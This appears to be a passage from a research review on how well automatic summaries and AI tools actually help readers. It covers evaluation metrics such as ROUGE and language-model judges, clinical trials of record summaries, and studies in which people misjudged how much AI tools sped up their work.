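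How useful a program's summaries are depends on the task. LexRank, which copies sentences that resemble many others in the article, was the worst of the eight programs for answering questions but tied for second for tagging. Across all the programs, usefulness for questions had almost no correlation with usefulness for tagging, so no single ranking could be right for both tasks.

These correlations also compare programs rather than individual summaries. Pu and colleagues asked whether programs with higher average ROUGE scores were more useful on average. Dorr and colleagues asked whether, among summaries of the same kind, people made better decisions with those that scored higher, which is harder to predict. A developer choosing between programs needs the first kind of evidence, but an area chair reading one summary would want to know whether that summary is any good.

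ROUGE is therefore a reasonable guide to which summarizing programs preserve facts that people might ask about, but a poor guide to which ones help with overall judgments. Nobody seems to have measured how well ROUGE scores correlate with people's accuracy in a matching task. The 2023 experiment tested too few programs to calculate a correlation. But BERTSum made readers less accurate despite its high ROUGE scores, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a summary will help.

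### What has replaced ROUGE

Researchers have long known about these problems, but language models made them more obvious. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries, but scores based on reference summaries tended to favour the other programs. There are now several alternatives to ROUGE.

Some scores use a reference but compare meaning instead of exact words. BERTScore turns the words of both texts into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are, so "fled" can partly match "left". QAEval generates questions and answers from the reference, then checks whether a program can find the answers in the summary.

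Other scores are trained on people's preferences. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a model to score summaries, so that a larger gap between two scores meant a higher predicted chance that someone would prefer the higher-scoring summary. They then trained a summarizing program to write summaries that scored well. But people who compare two summaries usually have no query in mind, so they have no reason to prefer the one with the detail that decides whether a document matches.

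The most common replacement today is a language-model judge, a language model instructed to grade summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The judge receives a definition of one criterion, a description of each grade from 1 to 5, the summary and usually the source article. The researchers then average the grades, weighting each by the probability P that the judge assigns to it: 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 5 × P(5). If the judge gives grade 3 a probability of 0.2, grade 4 a probability of 0.5 and grade 5 a probability of 0.3, the average is 4.1, which rounds to 4.

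Unlike ROUGE, a judge needs no reference summary and can recognize a paraphrase. But in this procedure it still receives neither the query nor the other candidates. One criterion, "relevance", means that the summary keeps the article's important content, regardless of who is reading it or why.

### How well do the judges agree with people?

Researchers mostly test judges by comparing their grades with human grades. SummEval, a popular collection for this, contains 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by 16 programs. Three experts and five crowdworkers graded each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

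Haldar and colleagues compared two fairly small judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with the experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 for three of the criteria and below 0 for fluency. The crowdworkers also disagreed with the experts about fluency, so the criterion may be part of the problem. The researchers then trained simple models to predict the experts' grades from the judges' internal activity, and these predictions usually matched the experts' grades better than the judges' own grades did. For Gemma 3, agreement on coherence rose from 0.50 to 0.68. This suggests that better methods could get more accurate grades from the same judges, though the target would still be an expert's opinion of the summary.

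Other studies have found more specific weaknesses:

- **Long documents:** *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested 14 automatic scores on seven collections. On scientific articles, one language-model score for accuracy had a correlation of −0.35 with human judgments, while SummaC, an older program designed to detect contradictions, reached 0.70.
- **Changing grades:** *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that judges can give the same text different grades when researchers run them again. On one set of tests, Llama 3.1 agreed with people only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer and larger models generally did better.
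- **Favouritism:** In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), judges tended to prefer summaries by language models to human ones, especially when the two shared few words.

Favouritism doesn't seem to be universal. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons with summaries by five language models, and both people and judges found the human summaries more informative. But the three graduate students who graded summaries for *References Matter* (2025) typically gave language models higher marks than human writers.

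Such conflicts are not surprising, since people often disagree about which summary is best. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts ranked 300 summaries of cancer research. Agreement among the experts was barely above chance (kappa 0.11), while agreement among the language models was higher (kappa 0.36). A judge can't agree closely with human opinion if people don't agree with one another, and high agreement between judges may only reflect shared habits.

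### Has anyone tested the new scores on readers' performance?

Some evidence supports the scores that compare meaning, but very little supports language-model judges. For example, *SUMFORU* (2025) presents a program that summarizes product reviews to help people decide what to buy. Language models graded its summaries for consistency, faithfulness to the reviews and fit with a shopper's priorities. The paper warns that using language models both to train a program and to evaluate it is circular, and calls for tests with users.

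Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) ran the best test so far in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 abstracts of medical papers and collected seven plain-language summaries of each, one by a person and six by GPT-4. 150 crowdworkers read summaries and answered three multiple-choice questions about each one, on the study's purpose, methods and results. Using the 459 responses that passed their checks for attention and speed, the researchers tested whether ten automatic scores predicted how many questions people got right.

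| Score | Change in accuracy for one standard deviation | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAEval | +0.039 | 0.013 to 0.065 | 0.035 |
| BERTScore | +0.011 | −0.015 to 0.037 | 0.655 |
| LENS, trained on human preferences | +0.006 | −0.020 to 0.033 | 0.717 |
| ROUGE | −0.001 | −0.027 to 0.025 | 0.961 |

ROUGE had no detectable relationship with comprehension, and QAEval was the only automatic metric with a significant one. If accuracy was scored from 0 to 1, people's accuracy was about four percentage points higher when a summary's QAEval score was one standard deviation higher. People's ratings of the summaries predicted accuracy about equally well, with effects between 0.037 and 0.048.

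QAEval's success makes sense because it tests whether a summary can answer questions, which is what the readers had to do. By the same logic, a good metric for matching would test whether a summary contains the details that distinguish one candidate from the others. QAEval would need changes to do this because its questions come from a reference summary. For the Calbuco article, they would be about the eruptions and the alert.

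Guo and colleagues did not include a language-model judge among their ten scores, and their readers had to understand one text rather than choose between several. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) have since collected 300 responses, including ratings and answers to comprehension questions, from 50 people who read summaries of medical research. They used a language-model judge to look for safety risks, such as summaries that reinforced a reader's biases, but other researchers could use the data to test whether a judge's grades predict comprehension. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tests 17 judges, again by comparing them with the human grades in SummEval.

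A language model could also do the reader's task instead of grading the summary. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tests this with daily stock market reports. Three experienced investors and three language models read reports by journalists or by GPT-4o, then picked stocks they expected to rise or fall.

The three investors' average accuracy was 37% with the journalists' morning reports and about 46% with GPT-4o's. A ROUGE score that used the journalists' text as its reference would have ranked the journalists' reports higher, because a text always matches itself perfectly. Three people who made only a few trades a day can't establish which reports are better, but the example shows how a reference can be a poor standard for judging whether a report helps people make decisions.

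Huang and colleagues recommend language models as standard test readers because the models' decisions are easier to reproduce than people's. However, in their own test of the evening reports, relying on the language models' results would have led to the wrong choice of report for the human investors. All three models were most accurate with the journalists' reports, at an average of 62%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o's reports on stocks that the journalists had mentioned. All three people did better with those GPT-4o reports, at 55% compared with 47% for the journalists' reports.

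## Do summaries by large language models help doctors find facts in patient records?

Prepared summaries have not clearly helped doctors find facts. In one experiment that seems to have tested this directly, physicians answered questions about as quickly and accurately with a language-model summary and the patient's record as with the record alone. A larger trial found a big time saving, but its tool answered specific requests from the user.

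Medicine is a useful test of whether better summarizers solve BERTSum's problems. A patient's electronic record can contain thousands of notes, and its readers are experts who know what they are looking for. Unlike someone matching documents, a doctor has many questions about one patient, but both tasks depend on details that a summary may leave out.

### Nineteen questions about each patient

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two Boston hospitals to review the records of eight real patients with heart failure. The physicians answered the same 19 questions about each patient, such as whether the patient had had a heart ultrasound in the past six months. They had up to 30 minutes per patient. For four patients they had only the record, and for the other four they also had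 a summary by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The two conditions alternated, and the order of the patients varied between physicians.

Verma and colleagues tailored the summaries to heart failure. They first wrote a template of the facts that doctors need about the condition, such as past procedures, drug doses and the patient's "dry weight" (their weight without excess fluid). GPT-4o extracted the information relevant to each item from a few recent notes. It then combined the extracts into one summary, flagging contradictions and listing the type and date of each source note. The 19 questions overlapped heavily with the template, which should have favoured the summaries.

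However, the program used only the latest notes of certain types, such as the last discharge summary and the last outpatient visit. Physicians could search the hospitals' entire record from before the patient's admission. No model could have included a fact in the summary if it appeared only in an older note.

| | Record and summary | Record only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes | 0.46 |
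| Correct answers | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0.42 |

With summaries, physicians were 51 seconds faster per patient and answered about 0.25 fewer questions correctly, but neither difference was statistically significant. Practice had a much larger effect on speed, with the average time falling from 12.50 minutes for the first patient to 8.57 for the last.

Physicians got about one question in eight wrong even with the whole record, judged against answers that two members of the team had worked out by reading the records with no time limit. Old, duplicated and contradictory notes make some facts hard to establish in a hurry. These summaries did not improve accuracy, although the physicians' errors left room for a good summary to do so.

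### Having a summary and using it

Physicians could choose how much to use the summaries, and they recorded for each answer whether they had relied on the summary alone or had also opened the record. They relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions. This share was 82.7% for questions about past heart procedures and 27.6% for questions about whether the patient had a reason not to take ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug.

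Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm that a fact is in a summary than to trust that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from the record. The physicians' caution makes sense, because a summary that mentions no bad reaction to a drug is reassuring only if it would reliably have mentioned one that was in the record. The same was true of the rivers missing from the Calbuco highlights.

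Physicians who used the summaries more tended to finish sooner (the correlation between use and time was −0.62). This doesn't show that the summaries made them faster, because the researchers assigned access to the summaries but the physicians chose how much to use them. A patient with a simple history is quick to review and probably has a complete summary that needs little checking. Verma and colleagues adjusted their analysis for the physician and the order of the cases, but not for the patient.

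The same problem affects the accuracy figures in the paper's abstract, 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without. These compare answers that physicians took from the summary alone with answers for which they used the record, and physicians may have used the record for the harder questions. The fair comparison is between the assigned conditions, where accuracy was slightly lower with summaries.

Physicians could avoid the record for seven questions in ten, yet they saved little time. With the record alone, they spent an average of about 33 seconds per question. At that rate, the six or so questions for which they still opened the record would have taken about three minutes, leaving more than six minutes for the thirteen they answered from the summary, or 29 seconds each. Either the summary was barely quicker to search than the record, or the questions for which they opened the record took longer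 than average. Finding the right note also takes time, even for a single question.

### What eight physicians can't rule out

The reported averages and their spread imply a rough 95% interval for the effect on time, from about one minute slower with a summary to nearly three minutes faster. A hospital would welcome a tool that saved three minutes per patient but would not pay for one that added a minute, so the result is consistent with either buying the tool or rejecting it. With this much variation between questionnaires, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a time saving only if the saving was at least about 2.7 minutes, over a quarter of the usual time.

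The accuracy result is more informative. The same calculation gives an interval from about five points lower to three points higher, so a loss as large as the ten points in the 2023 news experiment looks unlikely here. These physicians could and did go back to the record, so they were better protected than someone who has only the summary.

Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if about 60 questionnaires were independent, when all came from the same eight people. The effect of the summaries on time varied significantly between physicians, so another eight might have had quite a different average. Verma and colleagues also recruited physicians through referrals from other participants, which may have attracted people already interested in such tools.

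Verma and colleagues argue that the experiment probably underestimates the benefit. The questionnaire told physicians what to look for, whereas in a normal shift they have to remember this while people interrupt them, and they return to the same record several times. A summary that works as a checklist could be more useful in a normal shift. The physicians were keen to use the summaries, but the experiment did not test the summaries under those conditions.

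### A tool that answers the doctor's request

Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Duke Health, a US hospital system, built Scout on language models. When a user types a request, Scout searches the patient's whole record and writes an answer that links each claim to its source passage.

Twenty clinicians and other staff in seven specialties each completed ten cases in random order, five with Scout and five with the record alone. The tasks resembled their normal work, such as filling in a form for a meeting about a cancer patient's treatment. When they used Scout, they had to check its answers before finishing. A senior physician who knew the patients then graded the work without knowing whether Scout had been used.

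With Scout, the typical time per case fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a reduction of 37.6% (95% interval 31% to 44%). The time with Scout includes typing requests and waiting for answers. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a drop in quality of up to half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and the results ruled out a drop that large in accuracy, completeness and relevance. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout.

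A saving of this size is well outside the rough interval for Verma and colleagues' experiment, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why the results differ. One likely reason is that Scout was told what the user needed. But Scout also searched more of the record, made its sources easier to check, and could write much of the required document, which saves typing as well as searching. We can't tell from the trial how much each of these advantages contributed. The trial also involved only two to six people in each specialty, at the institution that built the tool.

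In a three-month pilot, about 200 people used Scout in their daily work and sent it 6,641 requests, 54% of which were for broad summaries or reviews of a patient's history. These broad requests are closer to what Verma and colleagues tested than to the specific tasks in Scout's trial, so the 37.6% saving may not apply to them.

Gao and colleagues checked every claim in five of Scout's outputs by hand. They judged six of the 187 claims unsupported, but two of those were true and lacked a proper citation. The other problems included outdated information and symptoms listed under the wrong heading. A language-model judge had flagged 17 claims as unsupported. Most of those flags were wrong, which is another reason to be careful with such judges.

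### Quality and time in other trials

In a Norwegian trial, physicians did better work but saved no time. Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, randomly assigned 93 physicians to three versions of a record system. The first had notes from a single source, the second had notes from several sources, and the third added summaries and visual displays to what the second had. The physicians read three complex real cases and wrote a summary and care plan for each, which the researchers scored against experts' criteria.

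More notes alone did not significantly change the scores. Adding the summaries and displays raised them by 6.5 points (95% interval 3.2 to 9.8), and the time physicians spent did not differ between the groups. This is good evidence that presentation can matter more than access to information. But the summaries and displays were tested together, so we can't tell how much the summaries contributed, and the trial was not designed to isolate the effect of a language model.

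Evidence from ordinary clinics is weaker. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (2025) reports that 17 clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the record before they had a summarizing tool, and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so the 18-second drop could also reflect easier patients or other changes over the six months.

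The same paper suggests that the tool helps the slowest reviewers most, because they had the largest reductions. However, people who are unusually slow in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next, with or without a new tool. The study also did not test whether clinicians found the right facts, and a review can be shorter because the doctor missed something.

### Rating the summaries instead

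In most studies of clinical summaries, doctors grade the summaries. Three recent studies compared summaries by language models with summaries by doctors. One favoured the model, one favoured the doctors, and one favoured neither.

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) studied the single sentence an emergency doctor uses to introduce a patient's case. For 99 visits, 21 emergency physicians saw GPT-4o's sentence and the original doctor's side by side, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) used 292 pairs of AI and physician summaries of stays at a Dutch hospital. Two clinicians from a group of eight graded each pair blind. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob,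 Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British general practitioners invented 70 realistic patient records. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarized every record in about 100 words, and three of the other doctors graded both versions.

| Setting | Measure | Language model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency department | Clinical utility, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.21 |
| Dutch hospital | Total quality, out of 15 | 14 | 14 |
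| UK general practice | Overall rating, out of 10 | 7.00 | 7.39 |

The first and last differences were statistically significant. But each study had features that make its ratings hard to interpret.

In the emergency study, the graders checked both sentences against the small set of earlier notes that GPT-4o had to work from. The original doctor had also met the patient, and could have included true information that wasn't in those notes. This might have lowered the doctors' accuracy rating, which was 3.40 against 4.18 for GPT-4o. The result was closer when Golchini and colleagues asked the graders which sentence they preferred. They chose GPT-4o's 50 times and the doctor's 38 times, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 57% of the comparisons, and the 95% interval of 46% to 67% includes an even split.

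In the Dutch study, GPT-4o's summaries were more concise than the doctors' but less complete, and these differences cancelled out when Mehri and colleagues added up the scores. A doctor looking for a particular fact won't find it in a summary that leaves it out, however concise the summary is. Although the typical total scores were equal, both graders were willing to trust the doctor's summary for use with patients in 95.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 85.3%.

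In the British study, the doctors who wrote the records also wrote and graded summaries, though never for the same record, and all of them were co-authors. About 90% of the time, they correctly guessed whether a person or GPT-4 had written a summary, so the grading was not effectively blind. Shemtob and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to leave out important information, but more likely to include unnecessary details. This seems to conflict with the Dutch result, but the Dutch study compared summaries of whole hospital stays with documents that doctors had written for actual use.

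More importantly, all three studies compared one summary with another. They don't show that reading a summary is better than reading the record, even if a language model writes summaries as well as a doctor. Shemtob and colleagues point out that their doctors took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a record, most of a standard ten-minute appointment in the UK, while GPT-4 took 16 seconds to summarize one. But a doctor would save most of that time only by not opening the record, and the study did not test what the doctor would then miss.

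### Writing from a draft

Language models can also write a first draft of a document for a doctor to correct. Takayama, Sado and colleagues tested this in a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 2026). They randomly assigned 21 eye doctors and trainees to two groups, and 17 completed the tasks. For each of six invented patients, participants wrote a discharge summary, which records a hospital stay, and then a referral to another doctor. One group edited drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model from Google, and the other wrote from scratch using templates.

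The drafts saved an estimated 59 seconds per discharge summary but added 53 seconds per referral, though neither difference was significant. Discharge summaries took around seven minutes to write from scratch and referrals less than three, so the change was proportionally larger for referrals. Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals vary more in style, so doctors had to rewrite more of the rigid drafts. The fixed order may also have mattered, because doctors who worked from scratch had just written a discharge summary for the same patient. They already knew the facts and had less need for a draft.

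The edited drafts were generally better than documents that doctors wrote from scratch. On a scale from 0 to 10, expert graders gave the edited discharge summaries an average of 7.8, those written from scratch 6.9, and the unedited drafts 6.0. The averages for referrals, in the same order, were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3. In the main analysis, the difference between editing a draft and writing from scratch was significant only for the referrals.

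These results don't show that the same text would help someone find facts. A draft saves typing even if the doctor already knows everything in it, but a summary helps a reader only if it reduces the time they spend searching. The doctor who edits a draft also has a duty to check it and has often treated the patient, so they may notice what is missing. A doctor who first learns about the patient from a summary doesn't have that knowledge to compare it with.

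Even doctors who are supposed to correct drafts can overlook mistakes. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, from Becker's, describes a study at a New York hospital system in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the text when the draft came from a language model. Senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. If the hospital had measured only the amount of work, the reduced editing would have looked like a success.

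Other pilots have had trouble with missing details. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (2026) reports that clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of the patient histories that GPT-4o drafted, and that 45% of the histories were not thorough. The tool did not clearly reduce the clinicians' mental effort. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that doctors at Stanford Health Care used AI-written text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges. It lists missing details as the main remaining concern.

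### Do mistakes in the text change doctors' decisions?

One wrong word in a summary can mislead a doctor. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), the study of 147 chart summaries in which omissions far outnumbered inventions, one summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe", which could lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment. The study collected doctors' comments on the summaries, so it doesn't show how often doctors would miss such an error before acting on it.

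Doctors do follow wrong advice from a language model. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For some physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions. Those who received the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Errors in a summary might do less harm, because a list of past treatments is less persuasive than a suggested diagnosis, but a doctor is also less likely to question what looks like a fact from the record.

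A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's conclusions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers trained a program to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests the doctors were not copying blindly, but the notes would look just as similar if they had ignored the chatbot.

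Larger trials of record summaries are under way. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* trial has randomly assigned 284 clinicians to use a summarizing tool or work as usual for 90 days, and Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden* lists another trial with a similar comparison. With 284 clinicians, the UCLA trial should be able to detect much smaller time savings than an experiment with eight. But its main outcome is how demanding clinicians say their work is. Time is a secondary outcome, and the registered outcomes do not include whether clinicians find the right facts.

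## Why do readers call a summary helpful when it has not helped?

Readers call a summary helpful mainly because they can't see whether it helped. In the news experiment, summary highlights led the average reader to make about one extra mistake in twelve hard questions and to take seven seconds longer per question. Hardly anyone would notice effects that small, so readers asked whether the highlights helped must judge by something else, such as how easy the work felt or what they expected of them. Researchers have tested some of the possible explanations, though mostly with tools other than summaries.

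### What readers said in three experiments

After the last question, Kim and colleagues asked everyone who had seen highlights whether the highlights were helpful. Most people in each of the four groups said yes, including the SHAP and BERTSum groups, which had both chosen the right article less often than people with no highlights.

The survey also asked which information had helped most. Most people in the BERTSum group named the highlights, as did most people in the Co-occurrence and Semantic groups, whose highlights did raise accuracy. The SHAP group had no clear favourite. A developer who saw only these answers would have had some reason to doubt SHAP but none to doubt BERTSum.

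Some BERTSum readers may have answered sensibly. They had to name the best of the information they had, and the affinity scores were no better than chance on hard questions. They also had to give one answer for all sixteen questions. The highlights probably helped with questions like the Yarmouk one, where the deciding detail was the article's main news. Readers are more likely to remember such a success than a sentence they never saw.

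In the Newsblaster experiment, McKeown and colleagues gave people 30 minutes to gather facts from about forty articles and asked them for ratings from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) after each topic.

| What participants rated | Headlines only | One-sentence summaries | Newsblaster summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than a web search | 3.37 | 3.39 | 4.14 | 4.10 |
| Read only the articles they needed | 2.83 | 2.70 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
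| Report was easy to write | 2.27 | 3.07 | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| Had enough time | 2.43 | 3.91 | 3.38 | 3.57 |
| Summaries told them what they needed | | 3.16 | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Summaries saved time | | 4.09 | 3.95 | 4.14 |
| Average, as reported | 2.75 | 3.39 | 3.47 | 3.56 |

Average satisfaction rose with each level of summary, from 2.75 to 3.56, although report quality did not differ significantly between the kinds of summary. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 2.75 average leaves out the two questions about summaries. On the four questions that everyone answered, the averages were about 2.73, 3.27, 3.39 and 3.44. Satisfaction still rose, but most of the increase came from having any summary at all.

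Everyone had the same 30 minutes, and over all four topics, people with one-sentence summaries wrote reports that scored almost exactly the same as those of people with only headlines. Yet the people with summaries were far more likely to feel they had enough time (p = 0.0001). They also rated their summaries 4.09 for saving time, although only 5% said the summaries had helped more than the articles.

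Newsblaster's users may have been right to rate it highly, because they wrote better reports than the headline group once McKeown and colleagues left out one topic. Their satisfaction was stronger than the evidence supported, but consistent with it.

All eight physicians who reviewed heart-failure records for Verma and colleagues said they were likely or very likely to use the summaries in practice, and seven expected them to save time. The measured saving was 51 seconds per patient, too small to distinguish from no saving. The physicians also rated the summaries after each patient, judging 93.1% very or somewhat clinically useful and 89.7% very or somewhat comprehensive.

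The physicians' forecast could still come true, though the experiment they had just taken part in gave them little evidence for it. The experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile saving, and the physicians were predicting how the summaries would work in their own practice, once they were used to the layout.

### What a single reader can observe

Readers in the news experiment found out the right answers only for the two practice questions. This lack of feedback is an obvious explanation for their good opinion of the highlights, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

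Feedback might not have helped much. When Kim and colleagues planned the experiment, they assumed that individual scores on the hard questions would typically differ from the average by about 2.4 questions, twice the loss from the summary highlights. A reader who learned that they had scored 4 out of 12 couldn't have told whether the highlights had lowered their score by a question or they were having an ordinary day. To detect the effect, the researchers needed more than fifty people in each group.

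Feedback probably does matter when a mistake is easy to see. Some of the physicians in Verma and colleagues' study noticed inaccurate or missing information in the summaries and said it made them trust the summaries less. They knew what to look for because they had a list of questions and the patient's record. Someone who overlooks the sentence about the rivers in the Calbuco article has nothing to alert them to the mistake. Readers may therefore rate a summary too highly when its main fault is leaving things out, because they are more likely to notice invented information than missing information.

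Readers may also call a summary helpful because they never do the task without the aid and so have nothing to compare it with. In the news experiment, each person was in only one group. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Verma and colleagues' physicians reviewed four patients with summaries and four without, and still expected summaries to save time even though they had been barely faster with them.

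### Earlier experiments with explanations

Researchers had seen the same mismatch with other aids before 2023. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues had people judge from a picture how much of a meal was fat, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI explained its advice either by showing similar examples or by stating a rule. How much people trusted or preferred a kind of explanation did not predict how well they did with it on the same task. Researchers often use a shortcut in such studies, asking people to guess what the AI would decide, but this gave different results from asking them to make the decision themselves.

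Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with more than 1,500 crowdworkers. People judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI that advised them was about as accurate as they were, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions. Its advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

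Kim and colleagues cite this study as an earlier case in which an aid's perceived usefulness differed from its measured usefulness. The study also suggests that this can happen when explanations make every answer more convincing, because people then feel surer each time they see an explanation, and wrong answers seem as well supported as right ones.

### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

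*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. It involved 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with the Claude models of the time.

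Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

This result is evidence against several simple explanations. The programmers had worked both with and without the AI tool, and had recorded the hours for each task themselves. They weren't generally bad at judging time, since their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Their mistake was specific to the effect of the tool. They may not have noticed it because no one did the same task twice. If a task takes three hours with AI, it is easy to believe it would have taken four without it.

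Expectation seems a better explanation. The programmers' estimate hardly changed after many hours of experience that should have corrected it. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Perhaps the programmers, at the end of the study, reported the common opinion of AI, slightly adjusted. The readers in the news experiment may also have reported what they expected, because the instructions had told them how they might use the highlights.

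The tools may also have made the work feel easier. Screen recordings show that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for its output and checking it. They also spent somewhat more time with no visible activity. Some said working this way took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease as a possible cause of the slowdown, but consider the evidence unclear.

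### What METR found later

In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust message than the slowdown. It suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

That suspicion was probably right. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Negative numbers in the table mean programmers were faster with AI.

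| Programmers | Tools | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR believes the true speedup is larger than these figures. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was most likely to speed up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. In its progress report for the same month, METR (2026) states more firmly that recent models speed programmers up.

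The programmers' belief that the tools saved them 20% would have been about right for the ten who returned and used the later tools. But when they formed that belief, it was wrong by about 40 percentage points, so the tools seem to have improved enough to make it accurate. If people give the same answer whether an aid helps or hinders them, we can't use their answer to tell which it does.

METR has not since repeated its direct comparison between what people believe and what a trial measures. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and academics, how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. When METR checked the seven people who had reported the most extreme gains, it could see the finished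 work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have been more careful because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, people can learn to correct for the error. But METR points out that its staff may also have overcorrected, or may do work that gains less from AI.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, attributes the 2025 misjudgement partly to inexperience with AI, and suggests that people may spend more time coding with AI because it is fun. Enjoyment could make slow work feel faster. Inexperience is a less clear explanation, because the programmers in the first trial did not obviously improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

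In November, METR tried a design that gave everyone AI and randomly assigned the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design avoids the problem of refusals, but it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

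### Smooth writing and polite answers

Readers may also mistake ease of reading for understanding. A highlighted page or a short paragraph feels manageable, so they may assume they have grasped the document. In the Newsblaster ratings, people with summaries found their reports easier to write and felt less rushed, which fits this explanation. But none of the three summary experiments separated how easy a text was to read from how much people understood.

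In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with knowledge of machine learning three abstracts of the same scientific paper: the original, a version edited by a language model, and one that a language model wrote from the full paper. Readers rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness. The trust ratings included trust in the research itself, which was the same in all three cases.

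Readers' beliefs about who had written an abstract also affected their ratings, even though they couldn't reliably tell who had written it. So ratings of a text depend partly on its polish and partly on who readers think wrote it. However, Akpinar and colleagues did not give readers a task that used the abstracts, and the editing may have made some abstracts easier to understand as well as more pleasant to read.

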